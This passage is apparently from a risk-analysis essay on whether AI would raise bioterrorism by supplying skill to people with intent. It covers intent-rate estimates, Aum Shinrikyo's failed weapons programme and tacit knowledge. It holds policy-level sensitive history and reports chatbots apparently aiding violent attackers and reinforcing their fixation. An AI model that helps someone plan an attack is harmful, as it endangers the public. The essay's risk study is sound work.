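American police forces have no general duty to report foiled plots to the federal government, and they may choose not to publicise them. Public sources list about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some of the specialists Righetti interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use ricin, which is over thirty times as many. They did not supply data, and the same multiple may not apply to viruses, because an attempt with ricin is much easier. But the public record also misses people who gave up or failed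 early. Better tools might help these people, so the undercount matters more to a forecast about AI than to a history of terrorism.

Terrorism also comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, and about half of the attackers were inspired by a group but had no connection to one. Some studies find that news coverage of suicides and public shootings leads to imitation. One widely reported biological attack, or even the discovery of a frightening virus, might similarly inspire people to try to cause an epidemic. But Covid-19, the most heavily reported disease in history, does not seem to have made Islamic State or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons, though lone actors may respond differently.

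A longer-term reason for doubt is that some belief systems favour mass death. *Who shapes global risk* describes two 2018 works by Torres as major early attempts to catalogue the individuals and groups who could destroy the world, on purpose or by accident. Righetti draws three kinds of ideology from this work. Apocalyptic believers may think the world must end so a better one can begin. Misanthropes may hate humanity, or believe ending life would end suffering. Some radical environmentalists want far fewer people, and Torres quotes one text whose authors would welcome "any new anti-Human viruses".

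Writing such a sentence takes far less commitment than spending a month in a laboratory. Torres supplies 15 case studies of people with something like this intent, and Righetti considers only about three of them close to epidemic terrorism. One is Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician who posted bombs in the hope of bringing down industrial society. Righetti guesses from cases like these that between 0.5 and 3 people with science degrees would pursue an epidemic in twenty years, which is 0.001 to 0.007 per million a year. Torres's cases are good evidence that the motive exists, but the rate Righetti derives from them is no higher than those from the historical record.

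Kallenborn and Ackerman think that, among eight billion people, a few will almost certainly conclude that wiping out humanity would solve their problems. But they also think an attack on that scale is currently much harder for one person than for several, and the members of a group would usually all have to share the motive. Few ideologies could unite a group around that aim. They name three candidates: the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed to make way for a new one, extreme environmentalism, and a strict form of the moral view that reducing suffering is all that matters. They know of no violent group that has openly adopted the last. They conclude that the likelihood of terrorists causing extinction or the collapse of civilisation is extremely low, at least in the near to medium term. That conclusion depends on attackers needing accomplices, so it would be weaker if one person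 with good tools could do the work of several.

### If anyone could do it

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a thought experiment in which skill and resources no longer limit who can attack. Building a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough. He thinks that nihilists, extortionists, people seeking revenge and people acting out of curiosity would have destroyed many cities.

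He reasons that if any randomly chosen person has a small but real chance of wanting to do this, some people in a large enough population will want to. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for those who would act to destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them. The size of this residual matters less as the number of people able to act grows, because the expected number of attacks is the product of the two.

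If everyone could start an epidemic, the wish to do so would not plausibly be rare enough to keep people safe. Suppose five billion adults had the ability. At Righetti's estimate of 0.03 per million, 150 of them would try each year. At 0.0005 per million, the median of his estimate from beliefs, two or three would. These figures are probably too low for Bostrom's case, because they count people willing to do a month's work, whereas his bomb-makers need only an afternoon.

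Real technology is harder to use than that, and Bostrom considers intermediate cases. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build a bomb of a few kilotons, he thinks the great majority of cities might survive. If they could instead use that year to make a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. A few attacks with contagious weapons can be enough for catastrophe, so rare intent becomes dangerous even when fewer people are able to attack.

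Righetti's AI case lies between these extremes, with about 1.4 million people who could carry out an attack. To expect fewer than one capable attacker a century from a group that size, the average intent rate would have to be below about 0.007 per million a year. The estimates from biological plots (0.01) and forecasts for non-experts (0.1) are above that threshold, while those from assassination plots (0.0025) and extreme beliefs (0.0005) are below it. So the existing evidence can't settle whether intent would be rare enough at that level of capability.

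Thought experiments like Bostrom's can draw attention away from the people involved. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) compares a world where almost everyone has access to many kinds of weapon able to destroy it with a world where a quarter of the population has access to one such weapon. The second world is safer if the two populations are alike, but it need not be if only the first is peaceful. Bostrom assumes a population with ordinary human variety, which seems fair.

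A stronger objection is that the thought experiment doesn't show whether the world is moving towards easy mass destruction. Bostrom treats that as an open question. The economist Robin Hanson, replying to him in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do ever more harm with guns, bombs, poison, germs or computer hacking. His point fairly challenges the claim that skill is becoming less scarce, but it doesn't support the claim that the rarity of intent alone would protect anyone.

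### Whether AI changes intent

Most versions of the reply to the scarcity argument assume that AI gives people skill but does not change their intent. Reporting in 2026 raised the possibility that chatbots also make some people more inclined to violence. In April 2026, Mother Jones described several attackers who had used ChatGPT. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a user who had described scenarios of gun violence, but decided the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police. Eight months later that user, an 18-year-old, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025 had discussed suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT and asked it practical questions, the last of them minutes before the shooting. The magazine also mentioned a man who blew up a vehicle in Las Vegas and a Finnish boy who made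 hundreds of queries over nearly four months to prepare for a school stabbing.

Its reporter interviewed five specialists in threat assessment, the work of judging whether a worrying person is likely to attack. Several believed chatbots were speeding up violent thinking as well as planning. Andrea Ringrose, who works in Vancouver, called the process "facilitated fixation." She said vulnerable people look for validation and find it, along with a plan of action they could not have put together themselves. Another specialist, who had seen about half a dozen recent cases, said that getting technical information made insecure people feel powerful.

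This is weak evidence that AI creates intent. Most of the specialists spoke anonymously about confidential cases, and they see only people who have already alarmed someone. One warned that individual examples do not prove the technology alone causes violence. The Tumbler Ridge killer had a history of suicidal thoughts, involuntary hospital treatment and immersion in violent material online. Nobody has published the chat logs from June 2025. OpenAI says more than 800 million people use ChatGPT, about a tenth of the world's population, so some attackers would use it even if it had no effect on them. To detect an effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use chatbots, and the magazine reported no such comparison.

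The cases also involve a different kind of intent from the one the scarcity argument is about. The attackers used guns, a knife and explosives against people in particular places, and nothing in the reporting suggests that any of them wanted an epidemic. A chatbot might encourage an angry person to shoot without changing the number of people who want to kill tens of thousands. Righetti says that some followers of doomsday, anti-natalist and eco-terrorist ideologies have already experimented with AI (anti-natalists hold that it is wrong to have children). This is a little more relevant, but it shows only that people who already held such views picked up a new tool.

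AI could raise the intent rate more simply, by making an attempt look worthwhile, which is why Righetti doubles the rate for the less expert groups in his AI case. He compares a person who expects a weapon to take a year and has a 1 per cent chance of success in mind with one who expects three months and a 20 per cent chance. The second is more likely to start, even if both have an equally strong wish to kill. AI might therefore lead some people who would otherwise have killed only if it were as easy as pressing a button to begin work on a weapon, without changing their minds about killing.

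## Whether skilled people are less likely to attack

Rare intent and rare skill give the most protection if they are negatively correlated, meaning that people with the skill to attack are less likely than average to want to. Amodei thinks this may be so today. Anyone able to release a plague, he writes, is probably a resourceful molecular biologist with a doctorate, a promising career and a "stable and disciplined personality". Such a person would gain nothing from mass killing and would put their future at great risk, so only malice, an intense grievance or mental instability would lead them to it.

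Skilled people may be less likely to attack because years of training screen out impatient and erratic people before they acquire the skill, and the career that follows gives the rest a reason not to attack. An AI system that coaches someone through the work bypasses both mechanisms. Amodei fears that AI could give a "disturbed loner" who wants to kill, but lacks the discipline and skill, the abilities of a virologist without the long training that few such people would complete. He describes this as breaking the correlation between ability and motive, and he expects it in any field where causing great destruction now requires great skill.

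He starts from an argument by Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) pointed out that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and that biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large programmes. Joy expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to let small groups cause mass destruction with knowledge alone.

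Amodei's claim that people with this knowledge are less inclined to kill is his own addition to the passage he quotes from Joy. He supports it with a description of a typical scientist and a few famous exceptions, not with data. Elsewhere in his essay, Joy recalls Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is murdered and releases a contagious disease. Amodei is more afraid of the reverse case, in which someone who already wants to kill gains the expertise.

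### What breaking the correlation would do

The table below uses invented numbers for a population of 100 million people, of whom 100,000 have the skill to cause a catastrophe and 10,000 are willing to. In the first column, skill and willingness are unrelated. In the second, skilled people are a tenth as likely to be willing. The third starts from the second, but AI has given the skill to one in ten of the people who lacked it, whether or not they are willing.

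| Invented numbers | Unrelated | Negative correlation | Negative correlation, then AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and willing | 10 | 1 | 1,001 |
| Skilled but unwilling | 99,990 | 99,999 | 10,088,999 |
| Unskilled but willing | 9,990 | 9,999 | 8,999 |
| Unskilled and unwilling | 99,890,010 | 99,890,001 | 89,901,001 |

The negative correlation cuts the number of people who are both skilled and willing from ten to one, and AI then raises it to 1,001. Without the correlation, AI would have raised it from ten to 1,009. So if Amodei is right about the correlation, it makes people safer now but hardly any safer once AI spreads the skill, and the number of skilled and willing people grows a thousandfold instead of a hundredfold. In the table, "breaking the correlation" means that the share of skilled people who are willing rises from one in 100,000 before AI to about one in 10,000 afterwards,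 the same as in the population as a whole.

This result depends on AI helping willing people as readily as it helps anyone else. Amodei says the best objection to his view is that bad actors may not use models that could in principle help them. Most people who attack alone are disturbed, he says, and may lack the patience for months of work, even with an AI to guide them. A disease is also hard to control and does not suit the military fantasies of many violent people. Killers also follow fashions. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s, but no change in technology explains the shift. In the example, if AI gave the skill to only one in a thousand of the willing, there would be 11 skilled and willing people instead of 1,001.

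Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection" because the motives of disturbed people can change for any reason or none, and because ideologically motivated terrorists, such as the 9/11 hijackers, will often put in a great deal of time and effort. The point about terrorists is stronger, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. He says that disciplined people usually have no wish to kill, yet someone who can work patiently towards mass murder already has much of that discipline. If AI supplies knowledge but not persistence, it will most help people who are hostile, patient and untrained, and nobody knows how many of them there are.

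### Wanting to attack and trying to

Righetti's intent rates seem to contradict Amodei's view. The rate for biology PhDs is ten times the rate for science graduates and thirty times the rate for people without a science degree. Several people he interviewed thought biologists would be more aware of the option, and that people who expect to succeed are more likely to try.

The 13 biological plots he counted support the same conclusion, since people with a scientific or technical degree seem to have been behind about half of them. In Righetti's model, such graduates are only about one in eleven of the people who could afford the equipment, so their rate of plotting would be about ten times that of the rest. But this estimate rests on very few plots, and the database may not cover the same population as the model.

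The two views are compatible, because Amodei is writing about who wants to kill and Righetti about who would try. In the invented example, skilled people are a tenth as likely as unskilled people to be willing. Suppose that each year one in ten willing people with the skill attempts an attack, but only one in a thousand willing people without it does, because the rest expect to fail. Before AI, skilled people then make 0.1 attempts a year, or one per million skilled people. Unskilled people make ten, or 0.1 per million unskilled people. Skilled people are therefore ten times as likely to try, even though they are much less likely to want to.

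Righetti's figures allow a similar calculation. He estimates that a biology PhD has about a 13 per cent chance of succeeding at both the laboratory work and the real-world operation, forty times a science graduate's chance. If people acted on a wish to kill in proportion to their chance of success, PhDs with that wish would be forty times as likely to act on it as science graduates who have it. But he estimates that PhDs are only ten times as likely as science graduates to try, so the wish would have to be a quarter as common among PhDs. By the same reasoning, it would be less than a tenth as common among PhDs as among people without science degrees.

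This is the pattern Amodei describes, but it comes from an untested assumption about how people respond to their chances of success. If would-be attackers ignored their chances altogether, the whole tenfold difference would have to come from desire, and Amodei would be wrong.

If people are more likely to attack when their chances of success are better, AI that gives novices skill also makes more of them try, which is why Righetti doubles their intent rate. In the invented example, AI raises the total number of attempts from about 10 a year to about 109, and the number by people with the skill from 0.1 to 100. If attempts rise in proportion to the chance of success, Righetti's AI case gives about 0.33 capable attackers a year, compared with 0.069 under his more cautious doubling. The number of capable attackers grows with the square of the chance of success, because a better chance both attracts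 more attempts and makes a larger share of them succeed.

The number of attempts probably doesn't rise in exact proportion to the real chance of success, because people act on what they believe their chances are, and someone planning mass murder with a chatbot may misjudge them. A tool that made its users overconfident would mainly lead to more failed attempts, each of which would give the police a chance to notice the person behind it.

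### Ivins and Kaczynski

Bruce Ivins, the suspected sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, was a microbiologist at the US Army's research institute for infectious diseases. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that he had acted alone and that the anthrax derived from a batch he had created and maintained. It also concluded that he was one of the very few anthrax researchers in the country who could have made such pure spores.

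Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that an independent committee found the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The committee took no position on his guilt. The Department of Justice and the FBI replied that they had identified him through the whole investigation, not science alone. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters*, his lawyer said there was "absolutely no evidence he did anything".

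If Ivins was guilty, he fits Amodei's account in one way, since Amodei names instability and grievance among the things that could turn an expert into a killer. But neither of the two mechanisms stopped him. According to CBS News (2011), a panel of behavioural experts concluded that he already had a long history of mental illness when he started at the institute in 1980, and that officials would have kept him away from anthrax if they had known. CBS News also reported that background investigators never interviewed his former psychiatrist, although he had named her on his disclosure forms.

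His career did not restrain him either, and according to the government, it gave him his motive. He had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years, the programme was failing, and he feared it would close. The programme revived after the attacks. Amodei treats having a lot to lose as a reason not to attack, but a person may also attack to protect what they have.

Righetti cites Ivins as a reason to expect more attempts from experts. The case supports him in that Ivins had the skill, the equipment and the anthrax to hand, but it is poor evidence about whether experts want to kill large numbers of people. Anthrax is not contagious, and two of the letters told their readers to take penicillin. In 2008, when Ivins knew he was under investigation, he threatened to kill co-workers, and Lawfare quotes the panel's finding that only his involuntary commitment for psychiatric treatment prevented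 a mass shooting. Despite his very rare biological skill, he seems to have planned to use guns when he wanted to kill people he knew.

Ted Kaczynski was disciplined but lacked expertise in biology. His bombs killed three people in 17 years, and one gravely injured the computer scientist David Gelernter, a friend of Joy's. Joy thought it lucky that Kaczynski was "a mathematician, not a molecular biologist". Righetti lists him among the people who might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been more accessible at the time.

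Kaczynski had a cause and enough patience to evade the FBI for nearly two decades, so he was neither a contented expert nor an impatient loner. Amodei believes that AI models without safeguards are approaching the point where they could guide someone with a technical degree, but not a biology degree, through the whole process of making a bioweapon. Someone like Kaczynski would gain more from such a model than either Ivins, who already had the skill, or a loner who would give up after a week. But Kaczynski's letter bombs do not show that he would have wanted to cause an epidemic.

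These two men are famous partly because they were so unusual, as Amodei says. Their cases show that skilled people sometimes kill, but comparing rates requires counting both the attackers and the population they came from.

### Engineers among violent Islamists

*Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?* (Gambetta and Hertog, 2009) lists 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. Of the 284 whose education could be traced, 69 per cent had at least some university education, while the university enrolment rate in the Arab world in the 1980s was about 12 per cent. Of the 178 whose subject was known, 78 (44 per cent) had studied engineering, compared with about 18 per cent of male students in their home countries.

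Amodei responds to evidence that terrorists are often well educated by arguing that if a successful attack takes great ability, those who succeed will be highly able people, even if such people are the least inclined to try. In the invented example, everyone who could succeed before AI is skilled, although skilled people are a tenth as willing to attack. The reasoning is sound, but it applies only to people who have succeeded at something difficult. Gambetta and Hertog counted members of groups, and most of the attacks those groups carried out were technically simple.

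The groups generally do not seem to have chosen engineers for their technical skills either. Gambetta and Hertog found no evidence that they did, and note that a few specialists usually made the bombs and that many engineers in Hamas held management posts with no technical function. So Righetti's explanation, that skilled people try more because they expect to succeed, does not account for these engineers, who seem to have been more willing to join.

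Gambetta and Hertog suggest two causes. One is that engineering may attract people who like clear answers and an ordered society. In a 1984 survey of American academics, 46 per cent of male engineers were both religious and conservative, the highest share in any field. Violent left-wing groups outside the Islamic world had almost no engineers, although many of their members were highly educated. The other is frustrated ambition. Middle Eastern governments encouraged talented students to take prestigious technical degrees, but from the 1970s there was not enough suitable work for them.

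Saudi Arabia is the exception, and it supports part of Amodei's argument. Engineers there could easily find good jobs, and only 2 of the 20 Saudi militants whose subject of study was known were engineers. Having a good career to lose does seem to hold people back, but years of training that don't lead to one can create a grievance instead. A long slump in jobs for biologists might therefore increase the danger from skilled people even if AI gave nobody new skills.

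Evidence from the West also gives Amodei some support. Among 265 Islamist extremists there, Gambetta and Hertog could find only 33 with any university education, even though enrolment is much higher than in the Muslim world. Amodei would predict roughly this, because most such plots need little skill and graduates in the West have better prospects. But even in the West, 13 of the 22 whose subject was known were engineers.

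Expertise in biology matters more than engineering for biological weapons, and the nearest group in the main sample is people who had studied medicine, pharmacology or the basic sciences. There were 23 of them, or 13 per cent of those whose subject was known. In Egypt and Jordan, these subjects accounted for around 10 per cent of male students. On this rough comparison, people with training close to biology were about as likely as other students to join a violent group, and students were much more likely to join than people who had never been to university. This is evidence against a strong negative correlation between education and willingness to use violence, at least where graduates struggle to find work. It is much weaker evidence about the wish to kill tens of thousands of people, because too few people have acted on that wish for anyone to compare experts with everyone else.

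## Money, helpers and persistence

An attacker with intent and some training still needs money, equipment, time and often other people, and has to keep the project secret throughout. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, tested these limits more fully than any other terrorist group. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on interviews with and letters from members, some of them on death row, to reconstruct the cult's attempts to make biological and chemical weapons.

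### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum began in the 1980s as a yoga school run by Shoko Asahara, an acupuncturist who came to preach that the world was about to end. By 1995, it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in three other countries, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Righetti cites estimates that the cult was worth between $0.5 billion and $2 billion, adjusted for inflation, and spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction.

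Aum Shinrikyo also had educated members. Hideo Murai, who directed much of the weapons work, had studied astrophysics and worked in research at Kobe Steel. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had been a graduate student at Kyoto University's virus research centre. Masami Tsuchiya, the main chemist, had a master's degree in chemistry, and Tomomasa Nakagawa was a doctor.

The programme followed a failed election campaign. In February 1990, Asahara and 24 followers ran for the Japanese parliament. The campaign cost about $7 million, and Asahara won 1,783 of roughly half a million votes. He decided that ordinary people were not worth saving. That spring, members tried to produce botulinum toxin, a nerve poison made by a bacterium. They brewed perhaps 450 tonnes of liquid and sprayed it from trucks near the parliament, the Imperial Palace, an airport and two American naval bases. Nobody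 fell ill. One member slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning.

In October 1990, police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Fearing a raid, Aum dismantled its weapons facilities. It resumed biological work in 1992, when Endo turned to anthrax. He had only a harmless strain that farmers use to vaccinate livestock. Later genetic tests on material from the 1993 attacks indicated that he had not made it deadly, though other members believed he had. One member said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that a homemade pump "spouted like a whale", and neighbours complained about the smell. Again nobody fell ill, including members who had breathed the material in.

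The chemists did better. Tsuchiya worked mainly from published literature and had made 10 to 20 grams of the nerve agent sarin by the summer of 1993. Murai then asked for 70 tonnes. About a hundred members built and ran a plant, which the United Nations later valued at $30 million including its contents, but it never produced any finished sarin. Aum made the sarin for its attacks in a laboratory, on a much smaller scale. In June 1994, members released some in Matsumoto, aiming at judges who were about to rule on a case involving the cult. The judges survived, but eight people nearby died and about 200 were injured.

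In January 1995, newspapers reported traces of sarin compounds near the cult's compound, and Aum destroyed most of its chemical stock. In March, it learned the police were about to raid it. Members hurriedly made a new batch, about half as pure as the sarin used in Matsumoto, and five of them released it on subway trains on 20 March. Danzig and colleagues put the toll at 13 deaths (now 14) and more than 6,000 injuries, probably only a few hundred of them serious. They believe purer sarin or a more effective release would have killed more people.

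### Why wealth and degrees were not enough

Danzig and colleagues conclude that Aum had plenty of money and little trouble obtaining information or materials. It lacked people with the right practical experience, and secrecy kept it from finding them. Aum could not advertise for a bacteriologist as a company would, so it gave the job to a trusted member trained in virology. It also tried and failed to recruit a Russian chemical engineer to fix its sarin plant.

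The cult's hierarchy made its technical problems worse. Endo's programme continued through repeated failures because of his standing with Asahara. Tsuchiya, who was more skilled, had to use a production method he considered inferior because the people who preferred it outranked him. Before one attack, an engineer warned that the truck Murai had devised for releasing sarin would catch fire. Murai overruled him, and the truck caught fire.

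The essay *Bioweapon.AI* argues that every failure in Aum's anthrax attack reflected a gap in knowledge, and that the attack might have succeeded with wider expertise. If so, an AI adviser could have helped Aum by supplying expertise without the cult having to recruit an outsider. Bleek is more doubtful. He thinks that even with a dangerous strain, the cult would probably have struggled to grow it, and its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to it. He adds that few outsiders would have fallen ill, because the methods of production and release were so crude. An adviser would have had to solve several problems in a row for leaders who were used to ignoring warnings.

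Aum's failure is therefore good evidence that money and degrees were not enough in the early 1990s, but much weaker evidence about a similar group today. Righetti notes that many claims about the difficulty of this work rest on cases from the 1980s and 1990s, and that laboratory methods have since become simpler. According to Fox News, Richard Danzig, the study's lead author, said that smaller chemical equipment and synthetic biology had increased the risk from small groups. But his team thinks a plant the size of Aum's would now be harder to hide. The cult also may not have reached the limit of its abilities, since Nakagawa believed it would have mastered mass production of sarin within a few more years.

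### What a programme costs

Righetti cites estimates of what governments have spent on biological weapons: $35 billion by the Soviet Union, $700 million by the United States, $80 million by Iraq and $30 million by South Africa. Aum spent $60 million, twice the South African figure, though its spending also covered chemical weapons. But no cult could match the Soviet programme's workforce. *Bioweapon.AI* quotes an estimate of more than 40,000 workers, including 9,000 scientists, of whom 1,000 to 2,000 were experts on deadly pathogens.

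The $10,000 to $100,000 that Righetti assumes for a lone actor looks implausibly small next to what Aum spent, which was 600 to 6,000 times as much. Part of the difference comes from the choice of weapon. Sarin and anthrax harm only the people they reach, so killing tens of thousands with them takes a great deal of material, which is why Aum wanted a factory. Righetti's attacker copies a virus that would spread by itself. His figure also covers only equipment, so months without a salary would add to the total.

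If he is right about the price, money does little to limit the number of attackers. He assumes that about 60 per cent of American biology PhDs and science graduates could pay it, and about 30 per cent of everyone else. Making the equipment free would increase the number of graduate attackers in his model by only two thirds. By contrast, he thinks 99 per cent of science graduates who could afford the equipment would fail in the laboratory.

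### How long attackers keep trying

Time is a stricter limit. Danzig and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that attackers need days to make an ordinary bomb, weeks for a chemical weapon, months for a biological weapon and years for a nuclear one. The longer the work takes, the more people give up or choose an easier weapon.

Righetti estimates that roughly half of would-be attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles. Of those who have put in one month, about 1/*t* are still trying after *t* months. That leaves 32 per cent after three months, 16 per cent after six, 8 per cent after a year and 4 per cent after two years. The range at one year is 2 to 30 per cent.

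The evidence for this is thin. Rose Hadshar used public reports to judge how long 13 plots with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons lasted, and found that at least 23 per cent went on for a year. Among 14 lone-actor plots, mostly with explosives, the figure was 7 per cent. Arrests cut many of these plots short, so the plotters might otherwise have persisted for longer. But someone who gives up after a few weeks may never appear in a database. The experts and forecasters in Righetti's survey put the one-year figure at 8 per cent. As a rough check, he also looked at how long people stick to diets and New Year's resolutions.

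Persistence matters because the chance of success rises with time. The median survey estimate of the chance that someone with a science bachelor's degree would make the virus was 0.8 per cent after three months, 3.5 per cent after six and 7 per cent after a year. The table applies these estimates and Righetti's drop-out rates to 10,000 such people who start, with the chance of success in under three months set to zero.

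| Time before giving up | People | Chance of success | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 6,800 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 to 6 months | 1,600 | 0.8% | 13 |
| 6 to 12 months | 800 | 3.5% | 28 |
| 12 months or more | 800 | 7% | 56 |

The total is 97 successes, or about 1 per cent, and 84 of them come from the minority who last at least six months. An AI system that helped only the most patient people would therefore have a limited effect. Even if it guaranteed success to everyone who worked for a year, the overall rate would rise to 8.4 per cent, below the 11 per cent in Righetti's AI case. But if it gave everyone who lasted three months a one-in-three chance of success, the rate would be almost 11 per cent. So he argues that AI has to speed novices up within the first three to six months to make a large difference.

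The same arithmetic raises a doubt about his AI case. His test is a trial in which AI adds ten percentage points to the success rate within three months. Volunteers in a trial may stay to the end, but he estimates that two thirds of real attackers would have given up by then. If AI added ten points for everyone who lasted at least three months, and no more for those who continued longer, the overall rate would be about 4.2 per cent, not 11. Reaching 11 per cent would require larger gains among people who persist for longer, successes in the first three months, or AI encouraging more people to continue. Each is possible, but the trial would not establish any of them.

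### Two counts of people with skill and access

Some people don't need to buy a laboratory because they already have one. Matt Sharkey of RAND and Michael Montague gave Olvera very different estimates of how many Americans could misuse viral genomes. In Montague's threat model, the hardest step takes place outside the laboratory. The table shows how they reached their figures.

| | Sharkey | Montague |
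|---|---|---|
| Starting group | 100,000 academic biologists and doctoral students | 400,000 to 700,000 people, including industry PhDs and technicians |
| Skill | 75% can do basic DNA work; a third of those left could work out the method from papers | 10% know how to turn a finished genome into a live virus |
| Equipment | 20–30% have access | 1 laboratory in 10 has it |
| Long, unsupervised access | No reduction | 1 person in 100 |
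| Result | 6,000 to 10,000, or 1.5 to 3 times as many with the private sector | 40 to 70 |

(Multiplying Sharkey's percentages exactly gives 5,000 to 7,500 academics, a little below his published range.)

Almost all of the gap comes from the row on unsupervised access. Without it, Montague's figure would be 4,000 to 7,000, close to Sharkey's for academics. Montague assumes that an attacker would need to work unnoticed in a shared laboratory for hundreds of days, and that only one person in a hundred could do so. The two experts disagreed about both how hard it is to produce the live virus and whether colleagues would notice someone using a laboratory at night.

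Montague's multiplication may give too low a number, because knowledge, equipment and the freedom to work unobserved probably occur together more often than chance would suggest. The head of a well-equipped laboratory, for example, is more likely than a junior technician to have all three. Someone who set up a private laboratory would avoid suspicious colleagues but would have to make it work without an institution's support. Sharkey's estimate may be too high, because it counts everyone who is technically capable, including people who could not finish unnoticed.

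The two counts also give different limits on what AI could add by teaching. If AI taught the missing method to everyone in Sharkey's group who had the basic skills and equipment, his academic figure would triple to between 18,000 and 30,000. If it taught everyone in Montague's group to produce a live virus, his figure would rise tenfold, but only to between 400 and 700. Both calculations hold equipment and privacy fixed. But if AI shortened a project from hundreds of days to a few months, more people would have the patience to finish it, and more could do so unobserved.

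### AI in place of accomplices

Accomplices bring skill and labour, but any of them may reveal the plot. In research that Righetti cites, lone-actor terrorists went an average of 1,900 days between their first preparations and their arrest, while groups averaged 370. He cautions that it is unclear how much illegal activity the lone actors carried out in that time. One member of Aum, Kazuaki Okazaki, who had helped to murder a lawyer and his family for the cult, fled with $1.5 million and later bargained for part of the money in return for his silence.

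An AI system that can explain, design and check work gives a lone actor some of the benefits of a group without this danger. It can also offer a second opinion, which Danzig and colleagues say was hard to get inside Aum. Endo blamed the failed anthrax attacks on the sprayer, others blamed the bacteria, and the cult could not safely ask an outside expert who was right.

Whether AI also removes a moral obstacle depends on whether the people it replaces would have objected. Few of Aum's members objected to killing. The leaders persuaded, isolated or killed those who did, and Danzig and colleagues found no evidence that members resisted when the cult moved from ordinary weapons to germs and chemicals. Replacing such followers with software would have removed very little restraint. The software would matter much more to someone who could never have found a willing chemist or biologist.

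Accomplices also do physical work. Olvera lists planning, coordination and help with buying supplies among the things AI can offer an attacker, and a software agent may be able to place an order. But a person still has to provide the money and an address, receive the delivery, handle the materials and carry the weapon to its target. An order also leaves the same trail whether a person or an AI places it, and a company that screens DNA orders may refuse it. Better advice on making a poison would not hide the purchase of its ingredients. In 2018, an Islamic State sympathiser in Cologne made the poison ricin, but American intelligence had already noticed his large purchase of castor seeds, according to *Bioweapon.AI*.

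Trusted people can help hide an attack in ways that software cannot. During the First World War, Anton Dilger, a German-American doctor working for Germany, grew bacteria in his basement near Washington to infect horses bound for the Allied armies. His brother and sister helped him, and *Bioweapon.AI* credits them with keeping the operation secret. An AI adviser would have been a poor substitute for his siblings, because Dilger already had the expertise.

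AI can therefore replace a plot's advisers more easily than its workers. This helps a lone actor copying a contagious virus, who needs little material and few helpers, more than a group like Aum, which needed about a hundred people for its sarin plant.

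## Skill that is hard to write down

Righetti thinks that 99 per cent of the science graduates who could pay for a laboratory would fail in it. An AI adviser can change that only if it can tell them what they need to know. But much of a biologist's skill may be tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people gain through practice or from a teacher and that written instructions do not fully convey. Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who introduced the term, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can ride a bicycle or pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how.

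The sociologist Harry Collins found the same thing in physics. In the early 1970s he studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. No laboratory succeeded from published papers alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Collins later sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds, which writers on biosecurity often call weak, somatic and communal.

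Weak tacit knowledge is what an expert could write down but hasn't, perhaps because it seemed too obvious to mention. A chatbot can supply much of this because its user can ask follow-up questions, whereas someone writing a paper has to guess what readers need to be told. But the model can only supply an answer that appears in text it has processed or that it can work out from that text.

Somatic knowledge is physical skill, such as a surgeon's steady hand. Nobody acquires it by reading, but a coach can shorten the practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI systems can now give tailored advice in real time by video and audio, and can provide "some kinds" of tacit knowledge. Even a modest time saving could matter. Righetti estimates that half of would-be attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles. If so, a coach who halved the time needed would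 double the number who lasted long enough.

Communal knowledge is spread across a team, so no single member has all of it. A model that has never worked with the team cannot pass this knowledge on, but it can provide a working knowledge of several disciplines in one place. Whether that is an adequate substitute depends on whether the job needs a team.

### What the weapons programmes found difficult

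The physicists who joined the Manhattan Project expected producing plutonium or enriched uranium to be the hard part. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner had advised him not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because the design work there would not be challenging. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi wrote in The Independent that the laboratory ended up employing thousands of people, many of them on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

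In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from this history that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Much of the disagreement about AI is over the words in brackets, because a good enough model might supply knowledge that nobody has yet put into words, but only if it can be put into words.

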